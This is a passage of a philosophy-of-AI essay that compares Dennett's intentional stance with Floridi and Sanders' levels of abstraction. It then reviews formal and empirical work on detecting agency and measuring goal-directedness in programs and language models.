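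### Rival sets of beliefs and desires

We may be unsure what a program wants even when we can predict it perfectly. One observer might say that the crude program wants to win and believes that the balance of pieces after its own move shows who is winning. Another might say that it wants only the best balance after each of its moves. Both would predict the capture on d4, and they would agree about every other move in every game, because the program always plays for the best balance.

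Dennett and McCarthy give the thermostat different beliefs. Dennett's can believe that the boiler is on, whereas McCarthy says that his has no opinion about whether the heat is on. McCarthy offers a way to choose between such accounts. He writes *B*(*s*, *p*) to mean that a machine in state *s* believes the sentence *p*, so each version of *B* specifies everything the machine believes in each state. He proposes criteria for judging each version as a whole. The beliefs should include the obvious consequences of other beliefs, be as consistent as possible, and change in reasonable ways as new information arrives. The machine should tend to do what it believes will achieve its goals. If two versions explain the same behaviour, we should prefer the one with fewer beliefs. This last criterion favours McCarthy's thermostat over Dennett's and ensures that stones have no beliefs.

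The criteria may still leave several good accounts. McCarthy suggests that we count *p* as a belief of the machine only if *B*(*s*, *p*) holds on every reasonably good account. We can extend this to the chess program's desires. On one account, the program wants a good balance of pieces for its own sake, and on the other it wants this as a means to winning. It wants a good balance on both accounts, so we can ascribe that desire to it. It wants to win on only one, so we should not ascribe that desire. What the two accounts share is enough to predict every move. This result depends on what counts as "reasonably good", which McCarthy deliberately leaves vague. If we admit more accounts, fewer beliefs will hold on all of them.

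McCarthy doubted that the problem would often arise in practice, and compared ascribing beliefs to solving a cryptogram. Nobody can prove that a solution is the only one, but people almost never find two different solutions unless the message is very short. Dennett adopted the comparison. A thermostat is like a very short message, whereas a human life supplies so much behaviour that radically different interpretations of it are a merely theoretical possibility. If two interpretations of somebody did turn out to be equally good, and better than any others, Dennett would deny that there was any further fact about which was right. (Whether this makes beliefs less than real is a separate question.)

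The comparison with a cryptogram is less reassuring about narrow machines than about people. More text helps with a cryptogram because a wrong solution will sooner or later produce nonsense. But more games by the crude program would not help us choose between the two accounts of what it wants, because both fit every move it could make. We would need to give it new kinds of choices, much as Dennett did with the thermostat. For example, we could let the program decide before each move whether to examine White's possible replies. If it wanted to win, it would have a reason to look, and would then leave the knight on d4 alone. If it wanted only the best balance after its own move, it would have no reason to look and would take the knight as before.

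## Whether Dennett's stances are levels of abstraction

To predict the crude chess program from the intentional stance, we keep track of the position and the beliefs and desires we have ascribed to the program. From the design stance, we keep track of the position and the program's sums. Each stance has its own list of variables, so it looks like a level of abstraction, and Floridi and Sanders think it is one. In their paper on the method, they discuss Dennett's scheme of three stances alongside two similar schemes from cognitive science, and argue that their method improves on all three schemes.

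### The criticism of Marr, Pylyshyn and Dennett

David Marr, who studied vision, held that we can fully understand an information-processing system only by describing it in three ways. A computational description of a pocket calculator covers what it works out and why that suits its purpose. An algorithmic description covers how it represents numbers and the steps by which it adds them. An implementational description covers the circuits that carry out those steps. Zenon Pylyshyn proposed a similar division into semantic, syntactic and physical descriptions.

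Floridi and Sanders say that we can readily write each scheme as a gradient with three levels, but they complain that Marr, Pylyshyn and Dennett do not separate three meanings of "level". A level of organisation is a layer that a system supposedly has regardless of how anyone describes it, such as the architecture of a word processor. A level of explanation is an approach that suits somebody's purpose, such as a beginner's manual that covers how to use the word processor but not why it works. A level of abstraction is a list of observables, such as everything that appears on the screen.

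According to Floridi and Sanders, all three authors give explanations a privileged role. These authors treat a level as the right one because it matches how the system is organised, but never justify their view of that organisation. A reader who accepts the explanation therefore also accepts a claim about what the system contains, perhaps without noticing. Floridi and Sanders call this a concealed ontological commitment, and think that anyone who starts by listing observables has to make it openly.

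Dennett chooses a stance by what it allows somebody to predict. In 1971 he called the decision to adopt the intentional stance pragmatic, neither right nor wrong in itself. Ascribing beliefs to a chess machine helps a player when the machine is too complex to predict from its program, but ascribing them to a lectern is no help to anybody. The player doesn't have to claim that the machine has a layer of beliefs inside it. Floridi and Sanders could hardly object to this justification, since they rank levels of abstraction partly by how well the levels meet our needs for prediction. The intentional stance also fits well with what they call a level of explanation, a kind of level of abstraction that somebody defines for a practical purpose without claiming to give the ultimate description of the system.

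Their summary also makes Dennett sound more like Marr than he is. They describe the design stance as concerned with the general principles for designing any system that could do the task, and the physical stance as concerned with how one might build it. For Dennett, both are ways of predicting a particular system, and a predictor needs only one of them at a time. The design stance also covers more than one level. Dennett wrote that we can make predictions from it "at several different levels of abstraction", depending on whether the smallest parts we consider are strategy-generators and consequence-testers, multipliers and dividers, or transistors and switches. If we include all of these, the gradient for a chess computer has five levels, not three.

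Floridi and Sanders are right, though, that Dennett leaves the choice of observables unstated, and whether a prediction succeeds depends on that choice. Dennett admits that the intentional stance cannot predict the exact words of a politician's speech, but thinks it can predict with great confidence that the politician will side with the unions against the party. He treats ignoring such detail as an advantage, and it often is. But if nobody fixes the observables beforehand, a predictor can wait to see what happens and then describe it in whatever terms fit the prediction.

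Floridi and Sanders leave open, at the end of their paper, why some levels, including everyday talk of beliefs and desires, seem privileged. Floridi's later book chapter, *The Morality of Artificial Agents*, adds that people always choose a level for a reason, and that this reason is what needs justifying. Dennett's reason is predictive gain, which is also his answer to the open question. Abel and colleagues also treat the stances as levels of abstraction, but they suggest that the intentional stance could become a principle for choosing between reference frames by their power to predict or explain. That seems closer to Dennett's practice, because he uses predictive gain to choose between descriptions, and a list of observables can't settle that choice by itself.

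### What a gradient requires

Floridi and Sanders assert that the stances form a gradient, but they do not construct one. Their definitions are precise enough for us to try, so we apply them below to the crude chess program. Neither Floridi and Sanders nor Dennett carried out this test.

Each level in a gradient has what Floridi and Sanders call a behaviour, a condition that picks out the combinations of values the system can really have. Suppose four observables record the colours of the four traffic lights at a junction. Each light can be green, so the observables alone allow all four to be green at once. The behaviour excludes that combination, assuming the lights work properly.

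A gradient consists of a finite set of levels, each with its behaviour, and a relation between each pair of levels. The relation pairs values at one level with the corresponding values at the other. If one level records a traffic light's colour and another records the wavelength of its light, the relation pairs red with every wavelength in a certain band.

Let *p*(*a*) mean that the more abstract level allows the combination of values *a*, let *q*(*c*) mean that the more detailed level allows *c*, and let *R*(*a*, *c*) mean that *a* and *c* correspond. The levels are consistent if, for every *c*,

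*q*(*c*) ⇒ ∃*a* (*R*(*a*, *c*) ∧ *p*(*a*)).

Everything the detailed description allows must correspond to something the abstract description allows. The condition would fail if our level for wavelengths allowed the lamp to shine blue but our level for colours allowed only red, amber and green.

Floridi and Sanders state the condition for every pair of different levels, in either order. Taken literally, it therefore also requires everything the abstract description allows to correspond to something the detailed description allows. But when they explain the condition, they mention only that the lower level must be consistent with the higher. This weaker reading is fairer to Dennett, because the intentional stance often allows several moves in a given position, and a program that always plays the same move there can make only one of them.

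### A blunder breaks the condition

At the intentional level, the observables are the position, the move, and what the program believes and wants. The behaviour comes from the question Dennett tells a predictor to ask: what is the most rational thing to do, given these goals, constraints and information? The behaviour allows a combination of values if the program believes and wants what a chess player ought to in that position, and its move is one of those that make the most sense given those beliefs and desires.

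At the design level, the observables are the position, the balance of pieces that would follow each legal move, and the move. A combination is allowed if no other legal move would give a better balance. The relation between the levels pairs a combination from one level with any combination from the other that contains the same position and move.

In the position with the unprotected knight on d4, the design level allows only the capture, and the intentional level allows only the six moves that deal with the threat of checkmate. Let *c* be the combination in which the program captures. Then *q*(*c*) is true, but every *a* that corresponds to *c* also contains the capture, so *p*(*a*) is false for each. The condition fails, so the two levels do not form a gradient.

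The condition covers everything the program can do, so a program that blunders in just one position out of a million fails it, as does one that blunders in every game. Dennett requires much less. In 1971 he called intentional predictions about chess machines precarious, but he accepted them because they came true regularly enough to be useful. A machine can therefore be an excellent intentional system even though its intentional and design descriptions are inconsistent by Floridi and Sanders's standard.

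We cannot avoid the problem by leaving the two levels unlinked. Floridi and Sanders describe gradients of unlinked levels only for levels with no observables in common, and both of these levels include the position and the move as observables.

Floridi and Sanders' term "emergent" fits the blunder. They apply it to behaviour that a detailed level allows but whose counterpart at a more abstract level breaks that level's rule. They say this typically happens because the abstract level leaves out a mechanism for simplicity. Here, the intentional level leaves out the fact that the program never considers White's reply. But they define emergence as occurring within a gradient, and their consistency condition for gradients excludes such cases. Taken literally, the two definitions mean that nothing is ever emergent, so one of them has to be loosened. If it is the definition of a gradient, the intentional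 and design levels might form one after all. We would then need to limit how many exceptions a gradient can contain, because Floridi and Sanders introduced the condition to ensure that the levels are related.

### Two repairs

One way to set such a limit is to make the rational description probabilistic. Dennett already speaks of high-probability moves, and Floridi and Sanders count the frequency of a value as an observable, even though any finite number of readings can only approximate it. In their example, a level that records one coin toss can't show whether the coin is fair, but a level that records a long list of tosses can. Similarly, we could record a long run of games and replace the rule that the program always makes a sensible move with the rule that it does so at least nine times out of ten. If the program's design leads to that frequency, the levels are consistent despite the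 blunders.

However, the new rule no longer excludes any particular move. The program may play sensibly nine times out of ten whether or not it takes the knight on d4, so we can predict a sensible move, but a bad one wouldn't show that the description was wrong. Dennett warned in 1971 that we have no predictive power at all if we can't exclude the possibility that a system will do something utterly stupid. That is too strong, because a prediction that is right nine times out of ten is worth having, but it shows how much of his original method we give up by adopting the new rule.

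We would also have to specify who the program is playing, because an opponent who notices its weakness can reduce the frequency of sensible moves by setting the same sort of trap in every game. We would have to choose the required frequency too. In the position with the knight, a program that picked at random from its seventeen legal moves would choose one of the six sensible ones about 35 per cent of the time. If most positions were like that one, a program with no strategy would satisfy a rule requiring sensible moves 30 per cent of the time.

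Alternatively, we can keep the strict rule and change the beliefs or desires we ascribe to the program, as Dennett recommends when a prediction first fails. If we say that the program wants only the best balance of pieces after its own move, taking the knight is rational. The intentional level then allows exactly the same moves as the design level in every position, so the condition holds.

But we had to read the code or watch the program blunder before we could ascribe this desire. The intentional stance was useful because a decent player could apply it after a minute's thought, without knowing how the program worked. The revised description still helps someone who has seen the program play and can't read the code, but it now states the program's rule.

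The revisions also need a limit. For any move, we can find a belief and a desire that would make it reasonable, even if it is only the desire to lose. If we could always choose them to fit what the program had just done, the intentional level would allow any behavior and be consistent with any design, even a lectern's. Revisions made in good faith can also become unmanageable. Dennett imagines a creature that infers "B" from "if A then B" and "A" on some subjects but not on others. We could replace the general rule of inference we ascribe to it with a separate rule for each subject on which it reasons correctly. As we add more of these special rules, we gradually move into the design stance.

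Both repairs have drawbacks because the two methods treat a failed description differently. Floridi and Sanders say that if the behaviour at some level doesn't fit the phenomena, we have either stated the behaviour wrongly or chosen the wrong observables. For Dennett, the fault may lie in the system. The crude program takes the knight, but it still ought to have left it alone.

Floridi and Sanders could include such a standard by treating it separately from the behaviour. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* treats morality this way, as a threshold on the observables, which an agent may respect or violate. With a similar threshold for rationality, a level could describe the program's move as a blunder without becoming inconsistent. But the threshold could only be used to evaluate moves, not to predict them. Dennett wants one description to do both, and the definition of a gradient does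 not allow that.

### Six systems under both tests

Even if we accept one of these repairs and write the intentional stance as a level of abstraction, the test for an intentional system would still differ from the test for an agent. The first is whether we can predict the system well by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and the second is whether it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. The table applies both tests to six systems.

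The last of these is a language model, a program that continues a text one short piece at a time. Training sets its weights, the stored numbers that determine how likely each possible next piece is. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, but the model receives the whole conversation so far as input each time it produces a new piece.

| System | Observables | An agent for Floridi and Sanders? | An intentional system for Dennett? |
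|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | What the naked eye can see from ten metres in ten seconds | No. It does not respond or change | No. We already knew it would stay where it was |
| Ordinary thermostat | Room temperature; whether the heating is on | No. It responds to temperature but does not change state unprompted | Barely. It "believes" the room is too cold and "wants" it warmer |
| Chess program with fixed rules | Positions and moves over many games | No. The way it chooses a move in a given position never changes | Yes, if it plays well enough for us to predict its moves by asking what is rational |
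| Learning email filter | Incoming messages, folders and the owner's corrections, but not the code | Yes. It reacts to mail, tidies up unprompted and sorts differently after corrections | Yes, if ascribing a desire to keep out junk predicts how it sorts new messages |
| Company | Dealings with staff and other organisations; internal decisions; changes of strategy | Yes. It interacts, makes changes of its own and revises how it decides | Yes, if its aims and information predict its decisions |
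| Language model, weights hidden | One conversation, piece by piece | Yes, if we count a change in how it answers as a change of rule | Yes, if ascribing beliefs and desires predicts its answers |
| Language model, weights visible | The same conversation, the weights, and the text the model receives each time | No. One fixed rule operates on a growing text | The same as with the weights hidden |

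Floridi and Sanders themselves give the verdicts on the rock, the filter and the company, and Dennett gives those on the thermostat and the chess program. The other verdicts come from applying their criteria to new cases. For instance, the verdict on the rock under Dennett's test follows from what he says about the lectern.

Changing the observables can change whether a system counts as interactive without changing whether it counts as an intentional system. Floridi and Sanders would count the rock as interactive if it were observed over a whole day, because it absorbs heat and gives it off at night. It would still not be an intentional system in Dennett's sense, since ascribing a desire for warmth to it would add nothing to what we can predict from physics.

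Floridi is less consistent about whether a thermostat is adaptable. *The Morality of Artificial Agents* lists an ordinary thermostat as adaptable but then says that a hospital thermostat, which monitors patients as well as the temperature, is not. A thermostat with a fixed setting does not seem adaptable, because it always responds to the same reading in the same way. Neither device is autonomous, so neither would be an agent even if it were adaptable.

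The chapter also describes a futuristic thermostat that would be an agent because it is autonomous and can regulate its own criteria for operating. Dennett's improved thermostat doesn't need this ability, since a sufficiently elaborate fixed program could do everything he adds. If Floridi and Sanders could see that its rules never changed, they would not call it an agent, however many beliefs Dennett ascribed to it.

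Learning similarly affects whether a chess computer counts as a candidate for agency. Floridi's chapter describes Deep Blue as having learnt from large numbers of games until its programmers couldn't explain its play in the terms that chess players use. On that description, Deep Blue is a candidate for agency, but a fixed program that played the same moves would not be. An opponent would have the same reasons for taking the intentional stance towards either machine.

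With a company, it is less clear what has the beliefs. If the price of flour rises, we might predict that a bakery will charge more for bread. We would make the same prediction whether we ascribed the desire for profit to the company or to its managers. Dennett says that predictions in economics are intentional and work because individual people are, in general, good approximations of the ideal operator in a market. That would suggest starting with the managers. Floridi and Sanders can avoid the question by recording how the company's strategy changes without asking who wanted it to change.

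### The language model

Language models are the hardest case for Floridi and Sanders's test. Suppose a user asks how far Oxford is from Rome and gets an answer in miles. The user then asks for kilometres from now on, and ten messages later the model gives the distance to Paris in kilometres. If we look only at the conversation, the model seems to have changed its rule for answering questions about distance. The model also produces many pieces of text after each message without further input from the user. We can count this as autonomy if we treat the software that feeds the growing text back to the model as part of the system.

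If we can see the model's weights and the text it receives, its rule has not changed. The request for kilometres is part of that text, and the same weights would give the same probabilities for each next piece of text whenever they received the same input. The conversation has much the same role as the beads in MENACE. Floridi and Sanders conclude that MENACE is not adaptable, and so not an agent, when we can see inside its boxes, which implies the same about the model when we can see its weights and text.

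Recording many games revealed that MENACE was adaptable. If the model keeps no memory between conversations, however, a new conversation starts without the request, and the model will probably answer in miles again. Somebody who compared the first answers in a thousand conversations would find no lasting change, and would have good reason to treat each conversation as a passing state of a fixed system, even without seeing the weights.

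Whether the model adapts therefore depends on which changes count as adaptation, which Abel and colleagues treat as part of the reference frame. The model adapts if it only has to give a different answer when the text gets longer, but not if its mapping from texts to probabilities has to change. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a reply to Floridi and Sanders, makes a related distinction between a user's view and a designer's view of a system that runs on a table of instructions, which may or may not be modifiable. Fixed weights resemble an unmodifiable table, and only someone with the designer's view can see that the table stays the same.

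Dennett's test does not depend on any of this. We can predict that the model will answer in kilometres by supposing that it wants to give the user a suitable answer and believes that the user prefers kilometres. The belief appears partway through the conversation and is gone in the next one, while the weights stay fixed. The prediction works just as well when we can see the weights, and nobody could replace it by working through billions of numbers by hand.

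Most of the disagreements in the table concern systems that Dennett would accept and Floridi and Sanders would reject, but the opposite can also happen. For example, an email filter might respond to every correction by adopting a new sorting rule at random, and clear out old newsletters unprompted. If we observed its messages, folders and corrections over several months, it would meet all three of Floridi and Sanders's criteria, even though its sorting never improved. Someone who took the intentional stance would expect it to heed the corrections, and would predict its sorting no better than by guessing.

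## What behaviour counts as evidence of agency

Floridi and Sanders look for a certain kind of change in a system's observables, while Dennett looks for predictions that come true more often than rival predictions would. Different discoveries count against each kind of evidence. For example, a mail filter that responds to every correction by choosing a new sorting rule at random passes Floridi and Sanders's test but fails Dennett's on the same record of mail.

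Suppose a learning email filter put a shop's messages in the inbox until its user corrected it on 1 December, and in the junk folder from then on. Its rule seems to have changed. But if records from earlier years show that the filter junked the shop's messages every December without any correction, it was probably following a single rule that depends on the date. More data at the same level of abstraction has then removed the evidence of adaptability. Reading the code instead moves us to another level, so on Floridi and Sanders's account, what we find there doesn't count against the original ascription, even though many people would find it decisive.

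For Dennett, the code matters only if it gives somebody a better or quicker prediction. The evidence against ascribing beliefs and desires to a system is a simpler rule that predicts its behaviour just as well, such as "the filter will treat each sender as it did last time". This rule may always do as well for familiar senders, but it gives no prediction when a new shop writes, whereas somebody who thinks the filter wants to keep out junk can still make one. A single message from a new shop can therefore be better evidence about whether the ascription is justified than a month of mail from familiar shops.

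Dennett did not specify which rivals to include or how to score them. Later researchers have tried to do both.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's comparison into a calculation. They describe a system as a device by giving a rule that links its inputs to its outputs, and as an agent by giving a goal that it pursues more or less efficiently. Any system fits both kinds of description, so they ask which kind makes its behaviour more probable. (They leave out the design stance.)

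Let *A* be the probability that the agent descriptions give to everything the system did, averaged over all the goals under consideration. Let *D* be the corresponding average for the device descriptions. If we start with no preference between the two, Bayes's rule gives

P(agent) = *A* / (*A* + *D*).

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. An agent wants one of the balloons and usually takes an optimal step towards it. A device chooses each move using only its previous move and the contents of the cell ahead.

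We can apply their formulas to a short invented path. The triangle is already moving right along a corridor. The shortest route to the magenta balloon continues along the corridor and then goes up through a side opening, while the other three balloons are behind the triangle. If an agent has taken the only best move at each of *T* steps, its goal gives the path a probability of 1/(*T* + 1). A device in a single unchanging situation gives it

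6 × *n*₁! × *n*₂! × *n*₃! × *n*₄! / (*n* + 3)!,

where *n*₁ to *n*₄ count how often it made each of the four possible moves, and *n* is the total.

After four steps to the right, *D* is 1/35, or about 0.029. The path has a probability of 1/5 if the goal is the magenta balloon and almost zero for the other goals, so *A* is about 0.052. The probability that the triangle is an agent is then 64 per cent, which is weak evidence because "keep going right" explains the path nearly as well as wanting the balloon. On the fifth step the triangle turns up through the opening. *D* falls to 1/280 because nothing a device can detect has changed: the cell ahead is still empty and the previous move was still to the right. *A* falls only to about 0.042, because an agent heading for the magenta balloon would make that turn. The probability of agency rises to 92 per cent.

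The table gives results that Orseau and colleagues published for longer paths. Each number is the negative natural logarithm of the path's probability, so a lower number means a better description.

| Path | As a device | As an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
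| Towards one balloon, then to another, if goals can change | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| The same path, if goals cannot change | 64.49 | 92.14 | Device |
| 100 random steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

The difference of 6.85 for the straight path to the magenta balloon means that the path is about 940 times more probable under the agent descriptions. This puts the probability of agency at 99.9 per cent.

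The calculation answers Stich's implicit question about what intentional predictions have to be more useful than, but the quality of the answer depends on the lists of goals and devices. The calculation classified one triangle, which turned whenever it met a wall, as a device. Orseau and colleagues admit that one might be tempted to say it wanted to avoid walls, but avoiding walls was not among the four goals. The formula allows only agents and devices, so it gives the random path a 92 per cent probability of coming from a device, even though neither kind of description explains the path well. Orseau and colleagues call the result a subjective probability because it depends on what the observer already knows and assumes.

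Longer lists of devices create another problem. If we include every device that a computer could simulate, some will contain a program for working out the best route to a goal. We can then describe any agent as a device by adding that program to the description. This adds a fixed length, and the agent description can never gain an advantage greater than that length, however much more we observe. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising each description for its computing time. Dennett's reason for taking the intentional stance towards a chess computer is similar.

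### A purpose for every behaviour

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) place no restriction on the goals that an observer can ascribe to a system. The system receives sensor readings and produces actions step by step. They represent its outward behaviour as a "transducer", which gives the probability of each possible next action and then turns into a new transducer according to the action taken and the reading received. To interpret the system, an observer imagines a "teleo-environment", a world for the system to act in that may register a success at each step. The system cannot detect these successes.

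Let *S*(*π*, *ε*) be the probability that behaviour *π* achieves at least one success in the imagined world *ε*. The behaviour is optimal for that world if

*S*(*π′*, *ε*) ≤ *S*(*π*, *ε*) for every other behaviour *π′*.

When this holds, we may interpret the system as believing that it is in that world and wanting to succeed there, whatever the real world is like. Usually many imagined worlds fit the same behaviour. McGregor and colleagues welcome this because they think an observer who takes the intentional stance can also choose how to apply it.

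However, any deterministic behaviour, meaning one that never involves chance, is the only optimal behaviour for some imagined world. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove this and its converse in their mathematical companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*. For a given system, they construct a world that offers a three-in-four chance of success at every step for as long as the system does exactly what it in fact does. After a single departure, success becomes impossible for ever. The actual behaviour is then certain to succeed eventually, while every other behaviour has some chance of departing before its first success. A behaviour that involves chance can't be uniquely optimal, because it is a mixture of other behaviours, at least one of which must do as well as the mixture.

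This generalises Dennett's lectern example. We can say, for instance, that the crude chess program takes the knight on d4 because it believes that any other move would ruin everything. McGregor and colleagues describe the theorem as "in a sense" a no-go result for attempts to identify agents by their behaviour, and mention the method of Orseau and colleagues as one that has to address this problem. That method can do so by considering only a few simple goals, but then whether it identifies a system as an agent depends in large part on which goals are chosen.

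McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework lacks Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is more productive for some systems than for others. They suspect that the missing part involves a system's limitations. One of their examples is a driver who wants to leave a motorway at the second of many identical exits, but can't remember whether any exits have gone by. Always turning off and never turning off both fail. The best policy is to turn off at each exit with a probability of one half, which succeeds one time in four. An observer who assumed the driver had a normal memory would count this random choice as evidence against the driver's rationality.

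Their work also makes precise how much an action's value as evidence of a system's beliefs depends on the system's goal. Suppose a system needs only one success and can't tell whether it has had one. Nine times in ten, it has already succeeded and is in room X, where action A would bring a second success. Otherwise it is in room Y, where action B would bring its first. It should choose B, because its choice affects whether it meets its goal only in room Y. An observer who thought it wanted as many successes as possible would conclude from this choice that it believed it was in room Y, although the odds are nine to one that it is in room X.

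### Frames and levels

Each of these calculations depends on choices that the behaviour doesn't settle. Abel and colleagues argue that this is true of every measurement of agency, taking the conditions for agency one at a time. To find the system's boundary, we have to decide what belongs to it, such as whether a stick is part of the person using it (an example from the physicist Niels Bohr). To find the source of an action, we have to choose which causal variables to include, because a wall that is knocked over may seem to have caused its own fall if we leave out the wrecking ball. To identify goals, we have to choose which reward functions count, because any behaviour is optimal if every outcome has a reward of zero.

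The reference frame that records these decisions is close to a level of abstraction, since both allow two observers to reach opposite verdicts without contradicting each other. But a level contains only observables. It leaves the boundary between the system and its environment implicit, though Floridi and Sanders need that boundary to tell input from an internal change. Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame arbitrary, whereas Floridi insists that people choose a level for a reason.

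If we follow Abel and colleagues' suggestion and use Dennett's standard of predictive power to choose a frame, we have to fix what the frames must predict before we compare them. Otherwise, a frame that records only whether a chess program's moves are legal would score highest on accuracy, because it would allow perfect predictions. Listing observables, Floridi and Sanders's first step, is a good way to do this, so it would come before Dennett's comparison.

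Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, reach the more pessimistic conclusion that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score only measures how well a formal model fits a system. Some of their examples concern goals that an agent can't affect. If a maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that wants cheese looks the same as a mouse wandering about.

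The problem of granularity is more serious, because the same behaviour can fit both broad and narrow goals. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, the protein in it, or relief from hunger. We could separate some of these goals by offering protein without cheese, or cheese to a mouse that has just eaten, but every experiment leaves finer distinctions untested. Goals are also harder to infer when other agents are involved. When two mice compete, a mouse that moves away from the cheese may be bluffing. To interpret its move, we have to model what it thinks the other mouse thinks, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out.

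These examples show that behaviour doesn't determine a uniquely correct goal, not that every goal fits equally well. Given Orseau and colleagues' lists and starting probabilities, the straight path to the magenta balloon favours an agent by about 940 to 1, whoever does the calculation.

### Changing the consequences of an action

We can test for agency by changing what a system's actions lead to and seeing whether it behaves differently. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. They object that a method like that of Orseau and colleagues looks only at what a system actually does and might therefore count the rock as an agent. Such a method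 also provides little evidence when the system makes only one yes-or-no choice, because no description in terms of a goal could be much shorter than the choice itself.

Their main example is a mouse on the middle square of a row of three. It chooses left or right, but the ice makes it slip the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with a probability of

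0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and if it chooses left, with a probability of 0.3. Now suppose we usually put the cheese on the left, and give the mouse enough trials to find out. If it switches to the left, that is evidence that it chose right because of the cheese. Making the ice reverse most of its choices should have the same effect.

A further experiment separates the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. We make the cheese equally likely to turn up wherever the mouse goes, so that the mouse's position no longer affects its chance of getting the cheese. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. We also have to check that the mouse stops adapting when its choice has no effects at all. If it continued, something other than the consequences of its choice would be causing it to adapt.

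The filter that picks its rules at random clearly fails this test. If we reversed the owner's tastes, the filter would go on choosing rules just as before. It changes its rule, as Floridi and Sanders require, but not because of what the rule does. MENACE passes, as long as the operator keeps adjusting its beads. If we changed the game so that three in a row lost, and the operator still rewarded wins, the machine would gradually come to avoid three in a row.

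For Kenton and colleagues, a thermostat alone is not an agent, because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if we rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Similarly, the process of training a program with rewards is an agent, but the finished program generally isn't, because it can no longer adapt. A language model with fixed weights is a less obvious case, because it may well press the other button if a user tells it that two buttons have swapped functions. Whether it adapts therefore depends on whether the experiment allows it to be told about the change in the conversation.

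The algorithms recover the correct causal structure only under strong assumptions. Every agent must make the best possible choice in every situation, and the experimenter must be able to change each relationship in ways the agent can learn about. If a mouse doesn't notice a change, or a person is too set in their ways to respond to it, the algorithms couldn't distinguish either one from a non-agent such as a rock.

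### Measuring language models

When a language model does a task badly, its behaviour may be evidence of a weak goal or of a lack of skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by comparing a model's performance with the best it could have achieved by using its abilities fully. Their measure is

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

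The model would score one half if its towers averaged 16 centimetres, where random choices would produce an average of 15 and full use of its abilities an average of 17.

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were noisy, with a typical error of 10 per cent. Everitt and colleagues first asked each model to estimate the height of one block, then used its errors to simulate how well it could choose blocks for the tower. They tested eight models in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks.

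Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, but even they appeared to fall slightly short on the tasks that involved measuring. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a stable property of each model.

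A low score shows that a model didn't fully pursue the goal in its instructions, but the model might have been pursuing another goal efficiently. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to finish quickly and keep their answers short, and measuring a block ten times would conflict with that. Dennett tells us to try explanations like this before we stop assuming that an agent is rational, and the score can't rule this one out.

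Dennett would also have us ask whether the system lacked information. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked inside a model to find out. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model whose weights are public, move through grids to a goal square, with each grid shown to it in full as text. On 7 by 7 grids, 97 per cent of its moves were among the best available, compared with 79 per cent on 15 by 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, but adding a useless key did. The model picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves were towards it. Someone who ascribed to the model only a desire to reach the goal square would not have predicted this.

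Arghal and colleagues then trained a separate small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. Before the model began reasoning about its move, the network identified about 75 per cent of the squares correctly. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. This suggests that many of the model's mistakes came from its false beliefs about the layout.

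The evidence for those beliefs is weaker than this figure suggests. Averaged over the grid sizes, 87 per cent of the model's moves were right for the real grid and only 83 per cent for the reconstructed one. By Dennett's standard, we would do better to ascribe to the model a true belief about the layout than the belief Arghal and colleagues decoded from its internal activity. They improved the fit by letting the reconstruction include several possible positions for the model and the goal, but that also allows more moves to count as right. Altering the internal activity changed the model's choices only when they altered every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. They therefore leave open whether the map they decoded causes the moves.

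Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, look only at outward behaviour and come closest to running Dennett's test. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked 16 questions, three that asked in different ways how likely something was and 13 that asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. They then used some of the answers to infer the model's degree of belief, a single number *z* between 0 and 1, and used *z* to predict the other answers.

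A single number can encode any behaviour at all if we may decode it however we like, much as an imagined world can make any deterministic behaviour optimal. Smolin and Wilder prevent this by restricting how beliefs lead to decisions. For a yes-or-no decision, they require

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × ln(*z* / (1 − *z*)), with *b* greater than 0,

where *p* is the probability of answering yes. A stronger belief must therefore always make a yes more likely. If a model's answers didn't hang together in this way, the predictions would fail, so the ascription of belief could turn out to be wrong.

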